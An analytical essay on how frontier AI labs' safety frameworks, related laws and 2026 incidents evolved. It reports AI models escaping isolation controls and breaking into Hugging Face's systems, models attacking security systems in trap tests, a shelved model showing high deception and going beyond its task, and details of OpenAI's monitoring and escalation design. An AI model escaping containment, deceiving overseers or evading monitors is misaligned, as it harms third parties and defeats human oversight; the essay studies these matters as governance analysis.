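Low grades have had less visible effect on other companies. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the 2026 index and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the Institute's survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were graded in both editions and still had not published a framework by the second. Mistral, which joined the index in 2026, had not published one either, although it had promised to under the Seoul commitments. A bad grade may matter little to a company whose customers and staff did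 not choose it for its safety record.

The case that graders influence labs would be more convincing if a lab adopted a practice soon after a grader criticised its absence, before any law required it, and gave the criticism as its reason. So far, there is clearer evidence that labs learn from one another's frameworks. OpenAI learned from Anthropic's and Meta's in April 2025, three months before SaferAI published its 65-criterion scores.

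## What caused the changes: timing, the authors' accounts and the law

OpenAI credited Anthropic and Meta with particular ideas in its 2025 revision, but labs seldom name their influences. For most other changes, the evidence is their timing and the lab's stated reasons. The dates can help separate four possible explanations, because each would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | Timing that would support it | Timing that would count against it |
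|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a rival | A lab adopts an unusual idea soon after a rival does | Labs make the same change before the rival's text is out |
| Pressure from rivals' speed | A lab loosens a costly commitment as rivals catch up or pull ahead | It loosens commitments that cost little |
| Shared outside cause | Many labs act just before one deadline, then stop | Labs act at scattered times |
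| Learning from use | A lab changes a rule after trying to apply it | It changes a rule it has never had to apply |

These explanations can overlap. For example, a deadline may prompt a company to write a framework, and the company may borrow from a rival's framework to finish it.

### How the first frameworks spread

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, about as long as a company might need to read a rival's policy and write its own, but the two labs also had a common source in METR. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite, worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and pitch it to developers. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI credits METR's proposal and "industry best practices" and does not mention Anthropic. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic had no influence, since companies have obvious reasons not to credit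 competitors, but METR's campaign could explain the timing even if the labs were not racing each other.

Google DeepMind's timing is clearer evidence of an outside cause. It published its first framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's but four days before sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, said signatories without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind probably wanted its framework ready for the Seoul summit.

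The signatories agreed to publish a document, and according to the law firm Freshfields, each also promised to set thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. Anthropic was one of the sixteen signatories. The pledge it withdrew from its own policy in February 2026 was therefore close to one that its main rivals had also made in Seoul, though nobody could enforce the Seoul pledge.

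METR's catalogue covered three policies in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025, a month after the Paris summit deadline. It still covered twelve that December. Competition between AI developers did not ease in those nine months, so it cannot easily explain why the number stopped growing. Mistral had signed at Seoul and still had no framework, so there was at least one company left to add.

The deadline explains the timing of these companies' frameworks better than their content. Companies that had promised to define "intolerable" risk needed some idea of how to do it, and Williams and Freund note that many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Imitation therefore probably did much to shape the frameworks, even those prompted by a summit.

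### Why Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments

Karnofsky says responsible scaling policies were originally meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about which risks were real. He says a long voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal. METR's first description of these policies allowed a developer to continue if others were rushing ahead dangerously, provided the developer admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

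Anthropic's first policy was firmer than that. Williams and Freund found that it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any rival that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. People therefore had some reason to take the 2023 promise seriously, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave.

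Both Karnofsky and Anthropic consider the first goal a partial success. The third worked out less well. Anthropic had expected to apply safeguards itself when a model crossed a threshold, and to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. But the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case to them.

Anthropic says three things combined to make the rewrite necessary: the evidence of danger was ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company could hardly meet the requirements for more capable models on its own. It could have formally kept its promise by defining the next levels of safeguards to be easy to reach, but it rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

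Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the original design. The ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks were ambitious but achievable, so they gave many teams a shared target. The next level was generally understood to require security against state-backed attackers. He thought Anthropic could reach that level of security in time only by pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Staff could either gamble on drastic measures that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement did not apply soon.

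He also felt strong pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because the opposite finding could have obliged Anthropic to stop. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account of this pressure deserves some weight because it is unflattering to his employer. It also fits the timing, since Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research two weeks after struggling to rule out that a model had crossed it.

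His claim that the new policy will reduce risk more effectively deserves more caution, because he led the work on it and Anthropic benefits commercially from being free to continue. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3, so his experience with the rules came mainly from preparing to meet them. The levels he most objected to never took effect, so Anthropic was acting largely on a forecast of how burdensome they would be.

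The two accounts also differ on politics. Anthropic lists slow government action among its reasons, while Karnofsky says he had known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely. Both could be right, but long-standing political conditions do not explain why Anthropic acted in February 2026. The approaching thresholds explain the timing better.

Rivals' speed matters in both accounts. In the RSP, Anthropic describes a collective action problem, but Karnofsky doubts that the race is a coordination problem at all. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer joint restraint to a race, because he believes that some companies close to the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Better monitoring might be enough to let the labs slow down together if they all preferred to, but someone would have to compel any lab that would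 rather win.

On either view, Anthropic has a strong reason to seek regulation. Williams and Freund thought it had done less to seek regulation than its own argument called for, although they recognised that the political environment made this difficult.

Karnofsky has also changed his mind about how a race to the top works. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies, but he now expects committed staff at some companies to do good work that other companies feel pressure to match. The bioweapons classifiers that several companies built are a plausible example, and comparing frameworks could miss this kind of imitation completely. The evidence for a race in the policy documents has been poor, but his new version is harder to test because it concerns practices that outsiders can only partly see.

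### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave as reasons

OpenAI mostly presented version 2 of its Preparedness Framework as the result of experience. It said that its old way of scoring safeguards was flawed and that advances in reasoning had made its compute trigger unreliable. This explanation is fairly convincing because both are specific technical problems that critics had recognised or could check. It does not cover the competitor clause, in which OpenAI openly prepared for rivals with weaker safeguards.

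Google DeepMind has given similar reasons in more general terms. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February, days before the Paris summit, explains that the company had applied the first version to models such as Gemini 2.0 and had drawn on wider research about security. The post twice describes the company's approach to deceptive models as "industry leading". Google DeepMind evidently thought it could gain some credit by being ahead on safety, which is the incentive a race to the top needs. The post also calls security a collective-action problem, an argument Anthropic made in its RSP a year later.

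In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) attributed version 3.0 to lessons from earlier versions, work with outside experts and "evolving best practices". They said the new threshold for harmful manipulation came from Google DeepMind's own research. They did not mention the EU's code of practice, but the dates suggest that it influenced the change. The final code, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to assessing four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold two months later.

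Neither company was following the other on this subject. Google DeepMind added the risk after OpenAI had dropped it, and OpenAI restored it only in its document for regulators, where it had a legal reason to do so.

The wording of later documents also suggests that the code influenced them. Version 3.1 of Google's framework and the Frontier Governance Framework both have a section on "risk acceptance determination", the code's term for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. Google also uses the code's wording when it promises an early review if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its framework is no longer adequate. Two labs' documents may therefore share such language because both labs' lawyers worked from the code, rather than because one lab copied the other.

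A company can also start from a template instead of the code itself. METR (2025) published a model framework for a hypothetical developer and put it in the public domain. The framework is based mainly on the EU code and partly on METR's catalogue of existing policies. Any company that fills in the blanks will end up with a framework similar to its competitors'.

### What the laws require a framework to contain

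Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, the part of SB 53 that covers frameworks, requires large developers to address ten subjects. They must describe how they set and assess thresholds, apply safeguards, review them before release or extensive internal use, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights, respond to safety incidents and govern the whole process. They must also describe how they update the framework, handle risks from their own internal use of models, and incorporate standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

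Nearly all of this only requires developers to describe their approach. A developer could satisfy the requirement on thresholds by explaining how it chose very high ones. But SB 53 also requires a developer to follow whatever it has written, and forbids materially false statements about its compliance. This gives written commitments some force, but it also gives companies a legal reason to make fewer of them.

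The EU code is more demanding. It requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and keep it that way, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The table compares the main requirements.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe how the developer defines and assesses them | Set risk tiers and justify the criteria for acceptable risk |
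| Safeguards | Describe how the developer applies them | Describe what it would need at each tier |
| Future models | No forecast | Estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Outside input | Describe the use of third-party assessors | Describe whether and how outsiders influence decisions to proceed |
| Unacceptable risk | No rule against release | Add safeguards and reassess before going ahead |
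| Quality of the framework | No minimum | At least state of the art |

The forecasting requirement is unusual. A lab must give a date range or probabilities for reaching the next tier, along with its assumptions, so regulators can see whether it expects to need stronger safeguards before it has them. Anthropic faced much the same problem with ASL-4, but its own policy did not require it to publish such an estimate.

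However, signing the code is voluntary. It is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose obligations apply whether or not a company signs. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code could harm innovation in Europe. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

Even the code has something like a competitor clause. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that a signatory need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. But each stronger open model raises the capability level at which the duty to protect weights begins.

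### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported the plan on 19 December, thirteen days before the law took effect. Anthropic said it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and keep the RSP as a voluntary statement of what it believed best practice should be. OpenAI made a similar division with its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026.

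The legal documents go further than the voluntary ones in some ways. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, for which the RSP has no threshold, and OpenAI's covers manipulation. OpenAI's also applies to smaller disasters. It defines a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would meet the first definition but probably not the second.

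In other respects, OpenAI promises regulators less than it does in its voluntary framework. Its legal framework reuses the wording of the High and Critical thresholds for biology and cyberattack as tiers 2 and 3, but leaves out the promise to halt development when a model reaches Critical. That promise is still in the voluntary framework. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation yet. It calls its approach exploratory because the risk area is new, and adds that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

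Companies have a legitimate reason to separate their voluntary policy from their legal framework, because they can set more ambitious voluntary goals if missing them does not expose the company to penalties. But the separation also lets a company withdraw those goals without changing its legal framework. Anthropic separated the two documents in December 2025 and removed its pause pledge from the voluntary one in February 2026. There is no evidence that it separated them in order to remove the pledge, and SB 53 would have allowed the removal anyway with a published justification. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that the separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single document.

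### Whether the law now supplies the floor

Anthropic hoped that voluntary policies would inform legislation, and this has largely happened. Anthropic cites SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code, all of which require developers to publish frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus around this kind of law, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

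The first labs to write frameworks probably influenced legislators more than they influenced one another. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require something companies already do than something nobody has tried. If he is right, a lab that abandons a demanding practice removes an example that legislators could have cited. Anthropic has kept its strictest standards as recommendations to the industry, but recommending a standard does not show that it is workable.

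By September 2025, Anthropic no longer seemed to expect competition alone to sustain labs' safety and disclosure programmes. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) warned that without the law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back" those programmes to compete. It expected the law to hold competing labs to the same disclosure rules. In December, it added that labs could no longer abandon these commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, it dropped several of its own commitments and published a long explanation. The law had worked roughly as Anthropic predicted, protecting disclosure but letting companies decide which commitments to keep.

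SB 53 therefore sets a floor by requiring a framework and specifying which subjects it must cover, but it sets a much weaker floor for safeguards. The requirement matters most for companies that competition had not prompted to act. Lawfare notes that the law turns the voluntary habits of a few developers into a duty for laggards such as xAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

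The EU code comes closer to setting a minimum for the substance of safety frameworks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices" and would improve safety if enough companies adopted it. California's law, by contrast, mostly follows what the leading labs already did.

In principle, the code could also act as a ratchet. Suppose one lab develops a much better way of detecting misuse. If the AI Office reads "state of the art" as the best method available, other signatories have to consider adopting it, and the standard does not fall if the first lab later stops using it. California's phrase "industry-consensus best practices" offers less protection against backsliding, because the consensus can fall if most of the industry lowers its standards. So far the code's wording only makes a ratchet possible. Its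 effect will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets "state of the art" and whether labs can argue that a cheaper method is good enough.

### What rivals changed after Anthropic's rewrite

Williams and Freund worried that rivals would use version 3.0 of the RSP as an excuse to promise less. If that happened, we would expect rivals to have loosened their rules on halting development or release in the months after 24 February 2026.

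| Date in 2026 | Lab | Main change | Does it fit the worry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Google | Earlier thresholds for some risks, higher recommended security against misuse | No |
| April | Meta | New framework, with "Do not release" replaced by "Deploy with mitigations" | Possibly |
| 28 May | OpenAI | New legal document, Preparedness Framework unchanged | No |
| 30 June | xAI | Numerical limit on dishonesty replaced by a general criterion | Only loosely |

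Google is the clearest counterexample, since the GovAI post on version 3.1 called the revision a meaningful improvement. Google published it only 52 days after Anthropic's rewrite. Its staff presumably knew about the rewrite, but a large company probably starts work on such a revision much earlier. Google also had less to withdraw, because it had never matched Anthropic's promise to pause training. Its revision shows that Anthropic's retreat did not set off an immediate race to the bottom, but is weak evidence about slower effects.

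Meta's case best supports the worry. It changed its most prominent rule on release within about two months, and the *AI Safety Index* panel counted it among the labs that had weakened their commitments to pause. But Meta still requires staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level before deployment. It also added far more commitments than any other lab in Zhu's count, which a company looking for an excuse to do less would not usually do. The new framework came soon after SB 53 took effect, so the law could explain its timing at least as well as Anthropic's example.

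xAI did weaken a commitment, but it had no conditions for halting development to remove. It had also made similar changes in August 2025, six months before Anthropic's rewrite. Its behaviour in 2026 looks like a continuation of its own habits.

OpenAI should be the most informative case, because its promise to halt development at Critical is the closest equivalent to what Anthropic gave up. OpenAI left the promise in place, but it may have done so either by choice or only because it did not revise the Preparedness Framework at all in those months. The rewrite it announced in August will be a better test, because OpenAI will have to decide whether to keep the promise now that one of its models has reached Critical.

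Rivals have been equally slow to copy the parts of version 3.0 that Williams and Freund liked. The GovAI post suggested that Google adopt something like Anthropic's Risk Reports, which version 3.1 of Google's framework lacked. OpenAI now promises to produce Model Reports and to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it does so to comply with the EU code. Williams and Freund had already noticed that Risk Reports contain broadly the information that California and the EU expect companies to provide. If other labs begin to publish similar reports, the resemblance alone will not show whether they were following Anthropic or the law.

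## What the labs did when the commitments became costly

A lab risks little by promising to halt development at a capability level that none of its models has reached. Once a model reaches that level, keeping the promise means accepting delays, paying for more computing or annoying customers. Labs first faced these consequences in 2025, over biological weapons. OpenAI faced them again in August 2026, when it suspected that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

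### Biological weapons in 2025

Anthropic acted first. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help novices make a weapon. In June, OpenAI described how it would strengthen its own safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. The first model it treated as High was ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user and was released on 17 July, eight weeks after Claude Opus 4.

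Customers of the two companies faced similar restrictions. Anthropic used classifiers to screen questions and answers, while OpenAI used one automated monitor to flag conversations about biology and another to judge whether an answer was dangerous. But outsiders could not tell whether the companies protected their model weights equally well, because only Anthropic had published a list of the attackers it meant to stop.

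OpenAI probably acted for its own reasons rather than because Anthropic had. In February 2025, three months before Anthropic's release, it had warned that its models were close to being able to help novices with known biological threats, and its framework already required safeguards at the High capability level. Still, the episode counts against a simple race to the bottom. OpenAI could have used the eight weeks after Anthropic's release to court customers who disliked Anthropic's filters, but it built its own filters instead.

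Neither company had proof that its model had crossed the threshold, but both applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's policy required this.

### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused labs of failing to keep their published commitments. For example, xAI promised in its draft framework of February 2025 to release a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI made no public comment at the time and published the revised framework in August.

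The accusation against OpenAI was more serious. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first programming model it treated as High for cybersecurity and the first model of any kind to be treated that way. At that level, the Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

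OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It promised to clarify the text.

OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company chose it when it had a model ready to release, and ten months later it had still not published a revised framework. By then it had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law, which would make it harder to bring a similar complaint about the Preparedness Framework. There is no sign that OpenAI separated the documents for that reason.

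### OpenAI and Astra

The dispute had concerned safeguards against models that misbehave inside the company, and OpenAI's models did this in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had reduced safeguards for an internal cybersecurity evaluation to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's later account, the models got past their isolation controls, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target.

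Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. It had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and on the main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. This may not have broken the framework, since OpenAI could argue that an evaluation is not large-scale internal use, but in that case the framework did not cover the setting where the most serious failure occurred.

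Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped all research cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It let runs resume case by case as staff moved them to better isolated environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from evaluations run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading lab had publicly delayed a model over its hacking abilities.

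On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause, described the new monitoring and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

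OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used for the monitored inference (running a model to produce output). Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high because the 20% applies only to monitored inference. If a lab used 40 of its 100 units of computing power for monitored inference, monitoring would take 8% of the total. That is still a lot for a company short of computing power, and OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its research.

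OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it formally rated Astra Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out that month as GPT-6 Astra.

### Which steps the framework required

Only some of this followed from the Preparedness Framework.

| What OpenAI did | Its reason | Did the framework require it? |
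|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident | No, because its thresholds concern abilities rather than incidents |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | It could not rule out Critical | Not clearly, because the duty begins when a model reaches Critical |
| Monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The Hugging Face incident and rising capabilities | Mostly not, because OpenAI rated Sol only High |
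| Held back its largest run until 28 August | It wanted stronger evidence of alignment and better security | Not clearly, because it had not yet rated Astra Critical |
| Added safeguards during Astra's development and before its release | The Critical rating | Yes |

OpenAI therefore did more than its framework required. It did not mention the competitor clause in any of its three posts on Astra. That clause would have obliged it to announce any safeguard it lowered because of a rival. However, an embarrassing security failure caused the largest slowdown, so the slowdown is weaker evidence that a written threshold can constrain a lab than the headlines about a "critical" model suggested.

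OpenAI's strictest promise was to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it never formally had to halt. From 7 August it treated Astra as possibly Critical, which allowed some development to continue under the new controls. It confirmed the rating 25 days later and announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient. Four days before that post, it had already restarted the large run for future versions of Astra.

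OpenAI spent those 25 days acting roughly as though the Critical rules applied, so the late rating did not let it avoid the safeguards. But a less careful lab could keep a model in the "cannot rule out" category until it was ready to sell the model. Anthropic's earlier rule, which required staff to show that a model was below the threshold, would have made this harder.

*Path to Astra* also contains the closest thing to a published Critical standard. According to OpenAI, safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI published these aims on the day it said it had met them, so nobody outside the company could have used them earlier to judge whether development should continue.

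Some of OpenAI's evidence was strong. The company built traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

At a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who tried ten jailbreaks would succeed at least once about 59% of the time if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also had classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals. Its judgement that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk depended heavily on these other safeguards.

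Some of the burden fell on customers. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

Anthropic had already restricted a model for similar reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, in June and said it was being "deliberately more conservative" about the launch. Anthropic's RSP has no cyber threshold, so the company also did more than its framework required. The two rivals restricted their strongest cyber models within three months of each other. OpenAI may have found it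 easier to limit Astra because Anthropic had gone first, but its own evaluations and the Hugging Face breach were sufficient reason to do so.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and its tendency to go beyond the task without checking back. OpenAI gave up a product that people expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

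The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception. OpenAI lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards only as research categories, so neither automatically blocks a release. OpenAI could still have rejected GPT-6.1 Astra under the framework if the model was as capable in cybersecurity as its predecessor, because a deceptive model that can break into hardened systems would be difficult to make safe enough. Jain's "bar" may have been the framework's safety requirement or a separate company standard. Without a published number, the public cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would reject another model with the same results.

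The cancellation is still better evidence than a promise, because OpenAI withheld a finished or nearly finished product for safety reasons while competing hard. It gave up less than a lab with nothing else to sell would have, since GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks before. The decision also came after a public breach, when another incident would have been especially damaging.

It also showed how quickly an alignment result can become outdated. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Later that month, the company found too much deception in the next version.

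On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI wrote this proposal into its next Preparedness Framework, it would apply a method Google already uses, but earlier, since Google does not require a safety case for further training. So far, OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and says it is preparing a framework to codify the practice.

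### Proposals to slow down together

Both companies had now slowed some of their own work, and in September 2026 their leaders began to argue for slowing down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei considered this access the key step for verifying any agreement on pace, and he committed Anthropic to providing it without waiting for its rivals.

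That order matters because Anthropic had argued in February that a single lab could not safely pause while others raced ahead. Letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so Anthropic could do it alone. If rivals did the same, each lab would have better evidence about whether the others were slowing down too, and joint restraint would depend less on trust.

The same month, OpenAI said it would work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also promised to advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In October it said concrete proposals on pacing would follow soon.

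On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used *People must remain in control of the future* to propose a starting point for shared safety standards. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. This brought OpenAI close to Amodei's general position that safety must determine the pace of AI development, but neither company had yet bound itself to slow down when the other did.

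Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models became public on the same day. Pausing was a much costlier step than publishing an essay, and Anthropic took it without a joint agreement. This is some evidence against the view that a single lab can do little on its own, although a company that pauses general release can still train models and use them internally.

### Evaluators inside the companies

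The proposal for embedded evaluators had practical results sooner. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR this kind of access. OpenAI announced its own arrangement, with different terms, 32 days later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
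| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | On site, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic gives one organisation, METR, broad access. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. An evaluator with broad access may find a problem that neither side thought to list, whereas an agreed scope gives the company some influence over which questions the evaluator asks. OpenAI uses more organisations, so its public assessment depends less on any one group's methods or relationship with the company.

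Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it could require redactions, as EconoTimes emphasised in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and those redactions turned out to matter.

OpenAI's arrangement is the best candidate for upward copying in the period. Amodei had called on every frontier company to adopt an unusual practice, and his main rival adopted a version of it about two months later. But negotiating with four organisations must have taken time, so OpenAI may have started before Anthropic announced its terms. Anthropic also cites a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If OpenAI signed it too, both companies had the same outside reason to act, just as the Seoul summit prompted many other developers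 to write their first frameworks.

The latest versions of the RSP and the Preparedness Framework predate both arrangements, so either company could end its arrangement without amending its framework. SE Gyges (2026) objects partly on this ground in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

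SE Gyges's comparison with financial auditing is apt on conflicts of interest. An accountant could not normally audit a company run by close friends. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but these conditions do not cover friendships. The comparison is even stronger on authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. The value of publishing depends on METR's willingness to release conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, which it did three times in the following weeks.

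### What METR found in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic offered Risk Reports as the main replacement for its pledge to pause, so their value depends largely on whether outsiders can rely on them. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely because the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage from the kinds of misalignment it knew about.

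Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact their review, and they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

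METR's review and Anthropic's report both call the risk "low", but a reader who saw only that word would miss that the rating depends partly on the model's limited capability. Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which weakens that part of the argument. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough ability to act covertly, and a failure of monitoring, with independent probabilities of 10%, 1% and 50%. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to act covertly and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 2.5%.

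Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of everything Anthropic published would therefore have had too favourable an impression of its monitoring, even though Anthropic had met its duty to publish.

METR published two further assessments on 5 November, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

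This disagreement matters because Anthropic's two remaining duties to delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research. If the early warning threshold is the same one, whether those duties can apply could depend on a borderline judgement by Anthropic's own staff. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have forced a delay, since the duties also depend on what rivals are doing.

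The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how a lab can use the right to redact. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed, as far as it could, the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so outsiders cannot check whether they would have agreed with METR's reading.

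The reviews also came late. METR published the second one 113 days after the date it assessed. OpenAI cancelled Astra's successor less than two months after first suspecting that Astra was Critical. A lab may therefore have trained and released a more capable model by the time a review appears, so reviews are more useful for judging a company's honesty than for stopping a particular model.

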